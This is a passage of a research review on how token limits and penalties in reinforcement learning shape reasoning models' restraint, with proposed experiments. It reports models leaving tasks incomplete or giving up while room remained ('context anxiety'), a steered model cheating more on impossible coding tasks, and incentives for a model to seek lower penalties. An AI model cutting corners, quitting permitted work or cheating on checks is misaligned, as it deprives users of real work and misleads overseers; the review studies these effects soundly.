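This removes the incentive to quit but creates an incentive to race the limit. If the controller cannot solve a question, it gets its best score by using the whole budget, and if it can solve the question, any length within the budget gets the same score.

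The results do not show how strongly the controller responded to this. Before reinforcement learning, it had already learned to imitate examples that ended with 0% to 40% of their budget left. Imitation alone raised a distilled 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy on AIME24 from 51.3% to 56.7% and cut tokens from 13,031 to 8,693. Reinforcement learning then brought accuracy to 60.0% and tokens to 8,200. On the easier MATH-500 set, the final controller used less than half the original model's tokens but lost about seven points of accuracy.

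A visible budget does little on its own. Ramp Labs showed coding agents a running count of their spending and gave them a tool to request more budget. The agents' behaviour did not change, and they never used the tool in over 5,000 turns. Ramp Labs suggests that models do not connect the count with their own decisions because training never rewards them for frugality. This fits the Apple results, in which untrained agents read the same budget messages as trained ones but made poor use of them. The argument about visibility therefore applies to models that were trained to act on the budget they see.

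Instructions about the length of a single reply may be an exception, since ordinary training already teaches models to follow them. For *Does Claude get desperate when it’s running out of tokens?*, the blogger wonderingaboutai made 250 calls to Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model from 2025. A hidden cap of 250 tokens cut off 82% of the answers, because the model wrote at its normal length. When the prompt said about 500 tokens remained, every answer was correct, and on a planning task the model planned about a third less before writing code. The comparison is loose, because the stated budget was twice the hidden cap and nothing enforced it, but the results are consistent with the idea that a model cannot adapt to a limit it cannot see.

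### Context anxiety

Claude Sonnet 4.5 is also the best-known case of a model that hurried near a limit. Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, tested the model at its release in September 2025 and found that it began to summarise its work and decide more quickly in order to finish as it approached the end of its context window (Fortune, 2025). Sometimes it cut corners or left tasks incomplete although it still had plenty of room. Cognition called this behaviour "context anxiety".

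The model also consistently underestimated how many tokens it had left and gave precise but incorrect figures, according to fischerafael's summary of Cognition's findings in *The model that learned to worry*. To fix this, Cognition turned on a version of the model with a million-token window.

Of the four behaviours, this is closest to guessing when time runs out. Answering early with 200 tokens left would be sensible under most of the rules in the table above. Here the model had many more tokens left, so it erred in estimating the limit rather than in how it responded to one.

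Igbinedion and colleagues gave six models 270 Tower of Hanoi puzzles that needed between 7 and 4,095 moves. In these puzzles, the player moves a stack of disks between pegs, and each extra disk roughly doubles the number of moves. A panel of language models searched the reasoning for statements that the task was too long for the available space. The team sorted failures into those where the model gave up for that reason and those where it tried and got the answer wrong.

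| Model | Failures where it gave up citing lack of space (%) |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 73.4 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 66.3 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 41.6 |
| o4 Mini | 19.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 10.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 5.1 |

The model that gave the phenomenon its name ranks near the bottom, so the behavior Cognition saw in long coding sessions does not carry over directly to a puzzle in a fresh conversation.

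After adjusting for the model and the number of disks, responses with such statements were 15 points less accurate. The correct ones were 54% longer than other correct responses. Igbinedion and colleagues attribute the behaviour partly to the poor estimates of token use, suggesting that a model gives up on a task it expects to take too many tokens.

The evidence for that cause is partial. The models gave their estimates after they had finished writing, so the estimates cannot show why they stopped. Some concern about the output limit may also be justified on the hardest puzzles, because writing out 4,095 moves at ten tokens each takes about 41,000 tokens before any reasoning, and the models' limits were typically between 60,000 and 128,000.

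The team also showed that training can reduce the behaviour. They fine-tuned a 20-billion-parameter open model on correct solutions whose reasoning contained no complaints about space. On five-disk puzzles, which were not in the training set, the rate of such complaints fell from 0.28 to 0.12 and accuracy rose from 76.7% to 83.3%. Accuracy on small path-finding puzzles, a task the model had not trained on, rose from 3.3% to 30.0%. A control model trained on all correct solutions, including those with complaints, fell to 46.7% on the five-disk puzzles but reached 23.3% on path-finding. Each test had about 30 puzzles, so the first model's gain on five disks amounts to two puzzles. Most of the path-finding gain seems to come from training on correct reasoning of any kind.

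Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026) describes patterns of activity inside Claude Sonnet 4.5 that correspond to 171 emotion words. In one long coding session, the pattern for "desperate" became active when the model noted how much of its token budget it had used. In separate tests on programming tasks with impossible requirements, artificially strengthening the "desperate" pattern made the model cheat more often, and strengthening the "calm" pattern made it cheat less.

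These two findings suggest that a shrinking budget could lead a model to cut corners, but Anthropic did not test this link from start to finish. The budget example is a single observation, and the experiments on cheating did not vary the budget. The work also does not show that the model feels anything.

### What would show the cause

None of these studies shows that cutoffs in training cause context anxiety. Igbinedion and colleagues did not vary any model's training limit, and Cognition observed one finished model whose training is not public. The anxiety could also come from pretraining on human writing, in which people with little time left hurry and make mistakes. Anthropic reports that the emotion patterns come largely from pretraining. Developers may also have trained some models specifically to keep track of their context window, which is another plausible cause.

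An experiment could separate these causes by training copies of one starting model with either a cutoff at 8,000 tokens, masking at the same limit, a per-token penalty, or a limit so high that almost nothing reaches it. Half of the copies would see a count of the tokens remaining. Each condition would need several random seeds, because scores in the Apple study differed by up to ten points between seeds.

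The test would then give every copy 32,000 tokens and, in some prompts, a false count of only 1,000 tokens remaining. If cutoffs teach models to hurry, the copies trained with a cutoff and a visible count should shorten their reasoning and skip checks in response to the false count much more than the copies trained with the generous limit. If all the copies hurry equally, the habit predates reinforcement learning. The response lengths of the copies trained without a count would show whether a limit they cannot see makes them finish early, and how far short of 8,000 tokens they stop.

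## What each rule teaches about restraint

A model shows restraint when it stops before anything cuts it off, because using more tokens is not worth it or not allowed. Short responses are weak evidence of restraint because they can have three causes.

A response can end in three ways. The software can cut it off, or the model can stop out of habit, having learned to write about the same number of tokens whatever the question. The model can also weigh whether to continue, stopping when the penalty for more tokens would outweigh their likely benefit. Obeying a stated limit is an extreme case of this weighing, in which tokens carry no penalty up to the limit and are never worth using beyond it.

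If developers remove the limit, an outside stop no longer has any effect, but a habit or a learned trade-off remains. Only the learned trade-off adapts to a new task. A model with a habit of writing 4,000 tokens wastes most of them on simple arithmetic, and that length may be far too short for a hard proof.

### Telling the causes apart

*Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) reports that one model hit its token limit on about 81% of the Cybench cybersecurity tasks it failed. Its token count on those tasks mostly reflects where the testers set the limit, rather than where the model would have stopped on its own.

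Testers can also state one budget and enforce another. *Local AI Agents in Power Electronics Simulation* (2026) gave agents a budget of 115,000 output tokens to build circuit simulations, and one model passed 1 of 48 runs. Doubling the budget raised this to 32 of 62. In a control batch, the task text still stated 115,000 tokens but the software allowed 230,000. All four runs passed, compared with one of eight before on the same two tasks. The improvement seems to have come from the enforced budget rather than the stated one, although four runs are very few.

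*Agent in a Bottle* (2026) used the same design on a larger scale. Agents had 5 million tokens to turn their abilities into reusable artifacts that use few resources, and many used up the budget. When the researchers still stated the budget but no longer stopped agents that exceeded it, some agents did much better. Those agents had known about the budget but failed to plan for it.

Habits are harder to identify. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (2026) compared eight leading models on 500 software tasks and found that some consistently used more tokens than others. The ranking was about the same on tasks that all the models solved and on tasks that all of them failed. This pattern fits habit, but it also fits a model that weighs the benefit of using more tokens against a low penalty for them. Separating the two explanations would require changing the penalty and checking whether the model's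 token use changed.

Training with a hard length limit can keep responses short even when the limit no longer applies. Skywork's Stage I responses stayed short with 32,000 tokens available, and grew again only when later training raised the limit. This fits a learned habit better than a model weighing whether more tokens would help.

### The case for a graded penalty

The argument that a graded penalty teaches restraint has three premises:

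1. A charge makes stopping worth something at every token.
2. The model learns this trade-off, and not just a typical length.
3. The trade-off carries over to new budgets, tasks and resources.

A constant per-token penalty rewards stopping sooner at any length. At 0.05 per 1,000 tokens, reaching the same answer 1,000 tokens sooner raises the reward by 0.05, whether the response ends at token 2,000 or token 12,000. Under a hard cutoff, stopping sooner doesn't change the reward if both responses finish within the limit. Some graded penalties don't reward brevity at every length. DeepSeek's penalty stops growing at its cap, and DAPO's starts only after a response has used four fifths of its allowance.

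A token penalty can also change when a policy stops. *Value-Conditioned Proposal Acquisition for Test-Time Reasoning* (2026) describes a policy that can either keep requesting proposed answers, some of them from the reasoning model R1, or stop. On MATH-500, a moderate penalty reduced calls by 13% and tokens by 8% with almost no change in accuracy (80.3%, compared with 80.0% without a penalty). A high penalty reduced tokens by another 16% but lowered accuracy by 3.5 points. The penalty mainly affected whether the policy continued, and had only a modest effect on whether it requested answers from R1.

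That policy makes a separate decision at each step, but a reasoning model trained with a per-token penalty gets one score for its whole response. Jayabahu and Adeleke blamed this for their failed runs.

A token penalty also needs to be paired with a reward for success. In *RLVP* (2026), agents trained only on a penalty for their conduct along the way, with no reward for the outcome, had a success rate of zero on every random seed. The same problem arises on a smaller scale when every answer in a group is wrong, because none of them earns the reward for success.

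The evidence for the second premise is mixed. DeepSeek trained with a limited number of effort levels, yet levels between those produce intermediate response lengths. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a similar combination of a stated effort level and a linear length penalty. The final model kept improving on DeepSWE, a software engineering benchmark, up to an effort of 512, where it solved 41% of tasks. In the second half of training, the median response length varied by less than 5% within each phase of the data mixture, so the penalty did not keep shrinking responses.

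Both results are consistent with a model that has learned a trade-off, but also with one that has learned a separate typical length for each effort level. Beam's effort setting both conditions the model and controls the token budget, so the penalty may not have caused the change in behaviour. Neither project reports results for a copy of its model trained without the penalty. Longer responses to harder questions would not show that a model has learned a trade-off either, because models trained only on correctness also write more on hard questions.

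*One Policy, Any Budget* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares agents trained with and without a graded reward, although for saving searches instead of tokens. The agents answered questions with a limited number of searches. A correct answer earned a bonus that grew with the share of the search budget left unused, and the bonus counted for less on questions the agent usually got wrong. On one set of multi-step questions, removing the bonus reduced the number of correct answers per search from 0.342 to 0.226 and accuracy from 37.5% to 34.8%. The bonus therefore taught the agent to search more efficiently without losing accuracy.

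A model also needs to estimate what using more tokens would achieve. Ramp's *Coding agents ignore their own budgets* tested six models as controllers that decided whether a coding agent should get more tokens. Refusing always earned half a point. Approving earned one point if the agent then succeeded and nothing otherwise, so approving was the better choice when success was more likely than not.

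Half of the 100 test cases would have succeeded with more tokens. The six controllers made the right choice 49% to 67% of the time when they saw only the state of the work, and every time when they were also told each task's chance of success. So models can already weigh the decision when they are given the chance of success, but they lack the estimate of how much additional tokens would help. A per-token penalty might teach a model to make that estimate, but nobody seems to have tested a model trained that way on the same decisions.

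### Carrying the trade-off to new situations

The third premise covers three kinds of transfer, and the evidence is strongest for transfer to new budgets. Apple's agents kept most of their advantage at budgets they had not trained on. Sun and colleagues trained with up to five searches and tested with up to eight. On one test set, accuracy rose from about 40% with five searches to about 42% with eight, while the best competing method levelled off at around 37%. Because the agents could not search once their budget ran out, the test shows that they used a larger allowance but not whether they would stop by themselves.

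The same problem affects *BudgetThinker* (2025), which uses special tokens to show the model what fraction of its budget remains. Its final training phase used budgets of 2,000 to 6,000 tokens, and its tests used budgets of 500 to 10,000. But in every test the software ended the reasoning at the budget, so even a model that ignored its budget would have stayed within it.

The best evidence of transfer to new tasks again comes from Apple, whose agents still responded to their step budgets on harder tasks and on a different assistant benchmark. DeepSeek reports that effort control learned on single responses "transfers faithfully" to long agent runs, and raising the effort from 25 to 100 increased the share of DeepSWE tasks solved from 66.0% to 74.2%. However, DeepSeek also applied the effort setting to agent tasks in training, so this is not a clean test of transfer.

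No study described here tests whether a model trained to save tokens also saves searches, money or time. Lamb and colleagues trained a separate agent for each resource and list managing several resources jointly as future work.

Learning restraint with one resource may not teach an agent restraint with another. Lamb and colleagues gave their agents different advice for each resource because the ways of saving differ. For example, putting several app calls into one block of code saves steps but not calls. Agents with tight step budgets learned to do this, and their reasoning tokens didn't count against their budgets. An agent can therefore learn to use less of one resource by using more of another.

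Sun and colleagues found that their search agents also used the fewest total tokens. Their token count includes the retrieved documents, which make up most of the total, so fewer searches automatically mean fewer tokens. The reward also included a length penalty, which gave the agents a direct reason to write less. The result therefore doesn't show that restraint in searching carried over to token use.

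DeepSeek also seems not to have relied on transfer when it trained teams of agents. It added a separate penalty for delay, calculated from the longest chain of steps that had to happen one after another. Unlike a per-token penalty, this rewards useful parallel work.

### The case for a firm limit

A graded penalty allows extra tokens whenever they raise the expected reward by more than the penalty. In the toy model with s = 3,000 and a penalty of 0.05 per 1,000 tokens, the best length is 5,700 tokens. If the reward for a correct answer were ten times as large, the best length would be about 12,600. This is sensible if tokens are merely expensive, but it fails a user who has a fixed budget or a deadline and wants the model to stay within it however important the question seems.

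*SARC* (2026), a framework for governing AI agents, uses a small example to make the point. A safe action earns 0. A risky action earns G with probability 1 − ε and breaks a rule with probability ε, which costs M. The risky action is better on average whenever

(1 − ε)·G > ε·M

With G = 1 and a 1% chance of breaking the rule, the safe action is better only if the penalty exceeds 99. For any finite penalty, the risky action is still better if its chance of breaking the rule is low enough. Very large penalties also overwhelm the rest of the reward signal.

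Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, argue more generally that developers should not turn a non-negotiable requirement into a penalty with a fixed weight. A weight does not specify what the model must achieve, so developers must find a suitable one by trial and error. In one example, they needed seven full training runs to reach the required sparsity in a network. A fixed weight also makes a requirement easy to relax unnoticed, because lowering the weight looks like ordinary tuning, whereas raising a stated limit from 8,000 tokens to 10,000 is a visible decision.

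They also show that for some problems no weight gives the required result. This can happen with token limits if accuracy follows an S-shaped curve. Suppose a question needs 4,000 tokens before there is any chance of a right answer, after which accuracy is 1 − exp(−(n − 4,000)/1,000). A limit of 5,000 tokens gives 63% accuracy, but no per-token penalty makes 5,000 the best length. If the penalty is below about 0.144 per 1,000 tokens, the best length is more than 5,900 tokens, and if it is higher, the best length is zero.

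A penalty that applies only past the limit can avoid these problems if it is steep enough. According to *CSPO* (2026), a smooth penalty generally matches a hard constraint only as its weight grows without bound, while some penalties with a sharp corner can match it at a finite weight. For a ramp that starts at the budget, the slope must exceed the budget's shadow price. Apple's ramp deducted 0.05 for each 10% over budget, so it discourages a small overrun only if going 10% over budget adds less than five percentage points to the chance of success.

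One objection to hard limits is that a model need not learn a boundary that something else enforces. Lamb and colleagues acknowledge this about their own truncation baseline, Trunc. Every training attempt stayed within the limit because generation was cut off there, which they say "is therefore not evidence that it has learned to stop without a cutoff". The objection applies to any run that simply ends generation at T. Such a run can teach a model to write shorter outputs, as Skywork's did, but the model cannot learn the limit itself if it cannot see it.

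The objection is much weaker against rules that let the model run over and then withhold the reward. "Zero if late" removes any gain from running over, but an agent that expects to fail within the budget also loses nothing by it, since it earns 0 either way. "Minus one if late" makes running over worse than stopping for such an agent, which is consistent with the high natural compliance under that rule in the Apple experiments.

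Ramirez and colleagues concede that a constraint satisfied on the training data may not hold on new data, and Apple's agents did not comply perfectly either. A hard limit in training therefore serves a more modest purpose: making the external cutoff rarely necessary.

### Asking for a larger allowance

Suppose a model could ask for more tokens. The value of that request differs between the training rules, which shows what kind of restraint each one rewards. The table lists the gain in expected reward, on the 0/1 scale, for the toy accuracy curve under either a cutoff at 8,000 tokens or a penalty of 0.05 per 1,000 tokens with no binding limit.

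| Change | Medium question (s = 3,000) | Hard question (s = 10,000) |
|---|---|---|
| Cutoff raised to 9,000, model uses the limit exactly | 0.020 | 0.043 |
| Cutoff raised to 9,000, length varies with a spread of 1,000 | 0.039 | 0.048 |
| 1,000 more tokens of allowance under the charge | 0 | 0 |
| Charge lowered by a fifth | 0.060 | 0.080 |

Under a cutoff, 1,000 more tokens raise accuracy by about two points on the medium question and four on the hard one. The gain is larger for a model that predicts its own length poorly, because the extra room also makes an accidental overrun less likely. A model trained this way would benefit from a larger allowance on nearly every question that is not easy.

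A graded penalty gives a model a reason to ask for more tokens even when it will finish in time. If the penalty ramps up from 6,000 to 8,000 tokens, a right answer at 7,500 loses 0.75 on the −1/+1 scale. If the whole ramp starts and ends 1,000 tokens later, the answer loses 0.25.

Under a pure per-token penalty, raising the token limit doesn't increase the reward, because the model would have stopped before the limit anyway. Lowering the penalty does. On the medium question, cutting it by a fifth raises the reward by 0.060, of which 0.057 comes from the smaller penalty on tokens the model would have written anyway. The model therefore has an incentive to seek a lower penalty rather than a higher limit. In DeepSeek's system, the effort level sets the penalty, so the equivalent would be to request a higher effort level.

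Some rules combine a limit with a graded penalty. Sun and colleagues reward a right answer for the share of its search budget left unused, so an answer that uses two searches gets 0.60 of that part of the reward with a budget of five and 0.75 with a budget of eight. Apple's capped penalty also divides usage by the budget. Under either rule, a larger budget can increase the reward even if the model doesn't use the extra.

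Masking does not penalize hitting the limit, so the model gains less by avoiding it. Extra tokens help only if the finished response is more likely to be right than the group's average response. On a hard question, the model could be better off without the extra tokens.

This argument is inferred from incentives, not from observed behaviour. Reinforcement learning strengthens only what a model does in training, and the models in these studies could not change their length limit or token penalty. A model trained under a cutoff may therefore never learn to ask for more tokens, even though they would help it. The incentive matters if developers let models request more tokens during training, or if a model comes to reason about its own rewards.

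### What models do when they can have more

The closest published test is Ramp's, and its agents had no special training on budgets. GPT-5.4, working as a coding agent with 50,000 tokens for each software task, never used the tool for requesting more budget. Ramp then made it choose, once the tokens ran out, between continuing with a larger budget and stopping. It chose to continue 97% of the time when approval was the default, and 79% of the time when the prompt presented the two options neutrally.

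The unused tool does not show restraint, since the same agent nearly always took more tokens when asked if it wanted them. Ramp points out that refusing amounts to self-sabotage for an agent told to finish a task, and that nothing in the set-up rewarded stopping. The 18-point effect of the wording also suggests that much of the choice had little to do with the state of the work. Ramp sells software for controlling company spending, so it has an interest in finding that agents cannot control their own spending.

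In *Where Should a Stuck Agent Spend Its Next Tokens?* (Lyu, Huang and colleagues, 2026), models that had failed a programming task could choose more thinking, a description of what the program must do, a report from running the tests, or nothing. Three of the four leading models chose the test report 95% to 100% of the time. The report was worth much less than the description, and these models gained less than they would have by choosing at random.

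These models did not seek extra thinking, which was reasonable because it was worth almost nothing to the strongest models tested. They also hardly ever declined help. Lyu and colleagues' results also suggest that transfer between resources is difficult, since a model that correctly judges the value of thinking can still badly misjudge the value of information.

Agents can also spend too little, which can be as much a mistake as spending too much. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave each of two research agents six days and $3,000 of credit for model calls, and encouraged them to use what remained. Both finished with more than half of the credit unspent and hours to spare, although their papers did not meet their own standard for success. Kirgis and colleagues call this poor resource awareness. An agent that weighed costs against benefits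 would have continued, because it had credit left and its work was not good enough.

None of these studies compares models trained under different length rules, so they cannot show whether a hard limit makes a model more likely to request tokens than a graded penalty does.

### A test that could separate the causes

A convincing test would train copies of one model under each rule, along with a control copy that earns reward only for right answers. It would then change one condition at a time. The three causes of short output predict different results:

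| Change at test time | Only an outside stop | Habit | Weighing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the limit, leave the prompt alone | Much longer responses | Same length | Same length |
| Double the stated budget | No change | No change | Longer on hard questions, little change on easy ones |
| Give harder questions | Longer responses | Same length | Longer where more tokens help |
| State a budget for searches instead of tokens | No change | No change | Fewer searches where they add little |

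The copies have to be equally accurate, or a model could look restrained just because training had made it worse. The testers could adjust the strength of each penalty until all the copies scored the same with a generous token allowance, then compare how many tokens they use. They would also need several random seeds for each rule. Most of the Apple comparisons used only one, which is too few to rank the leading rules reliably.

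Parts of this test already exist. *Agent in a Bottle* removed the cutoff while keeping the stated budget, and Lamb and colleagues measured compliance without a cutoff at budgets the agents had not seen. The resource swap is missing, but it would take little work to add because Apple's software already supports budgets for tokens, app calls and steps. An agent trained on token budgets could be tested on app-call budgets without further training.

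The same copies could also have a tool for requesting more tokens, with neutral wording and a stated penalty for each request. A model that weighs the penalty should use the tool only on questions where more tokens would probably help. If it uses the tool every time or never, it has not learned to judge what the extra tokens are worth.
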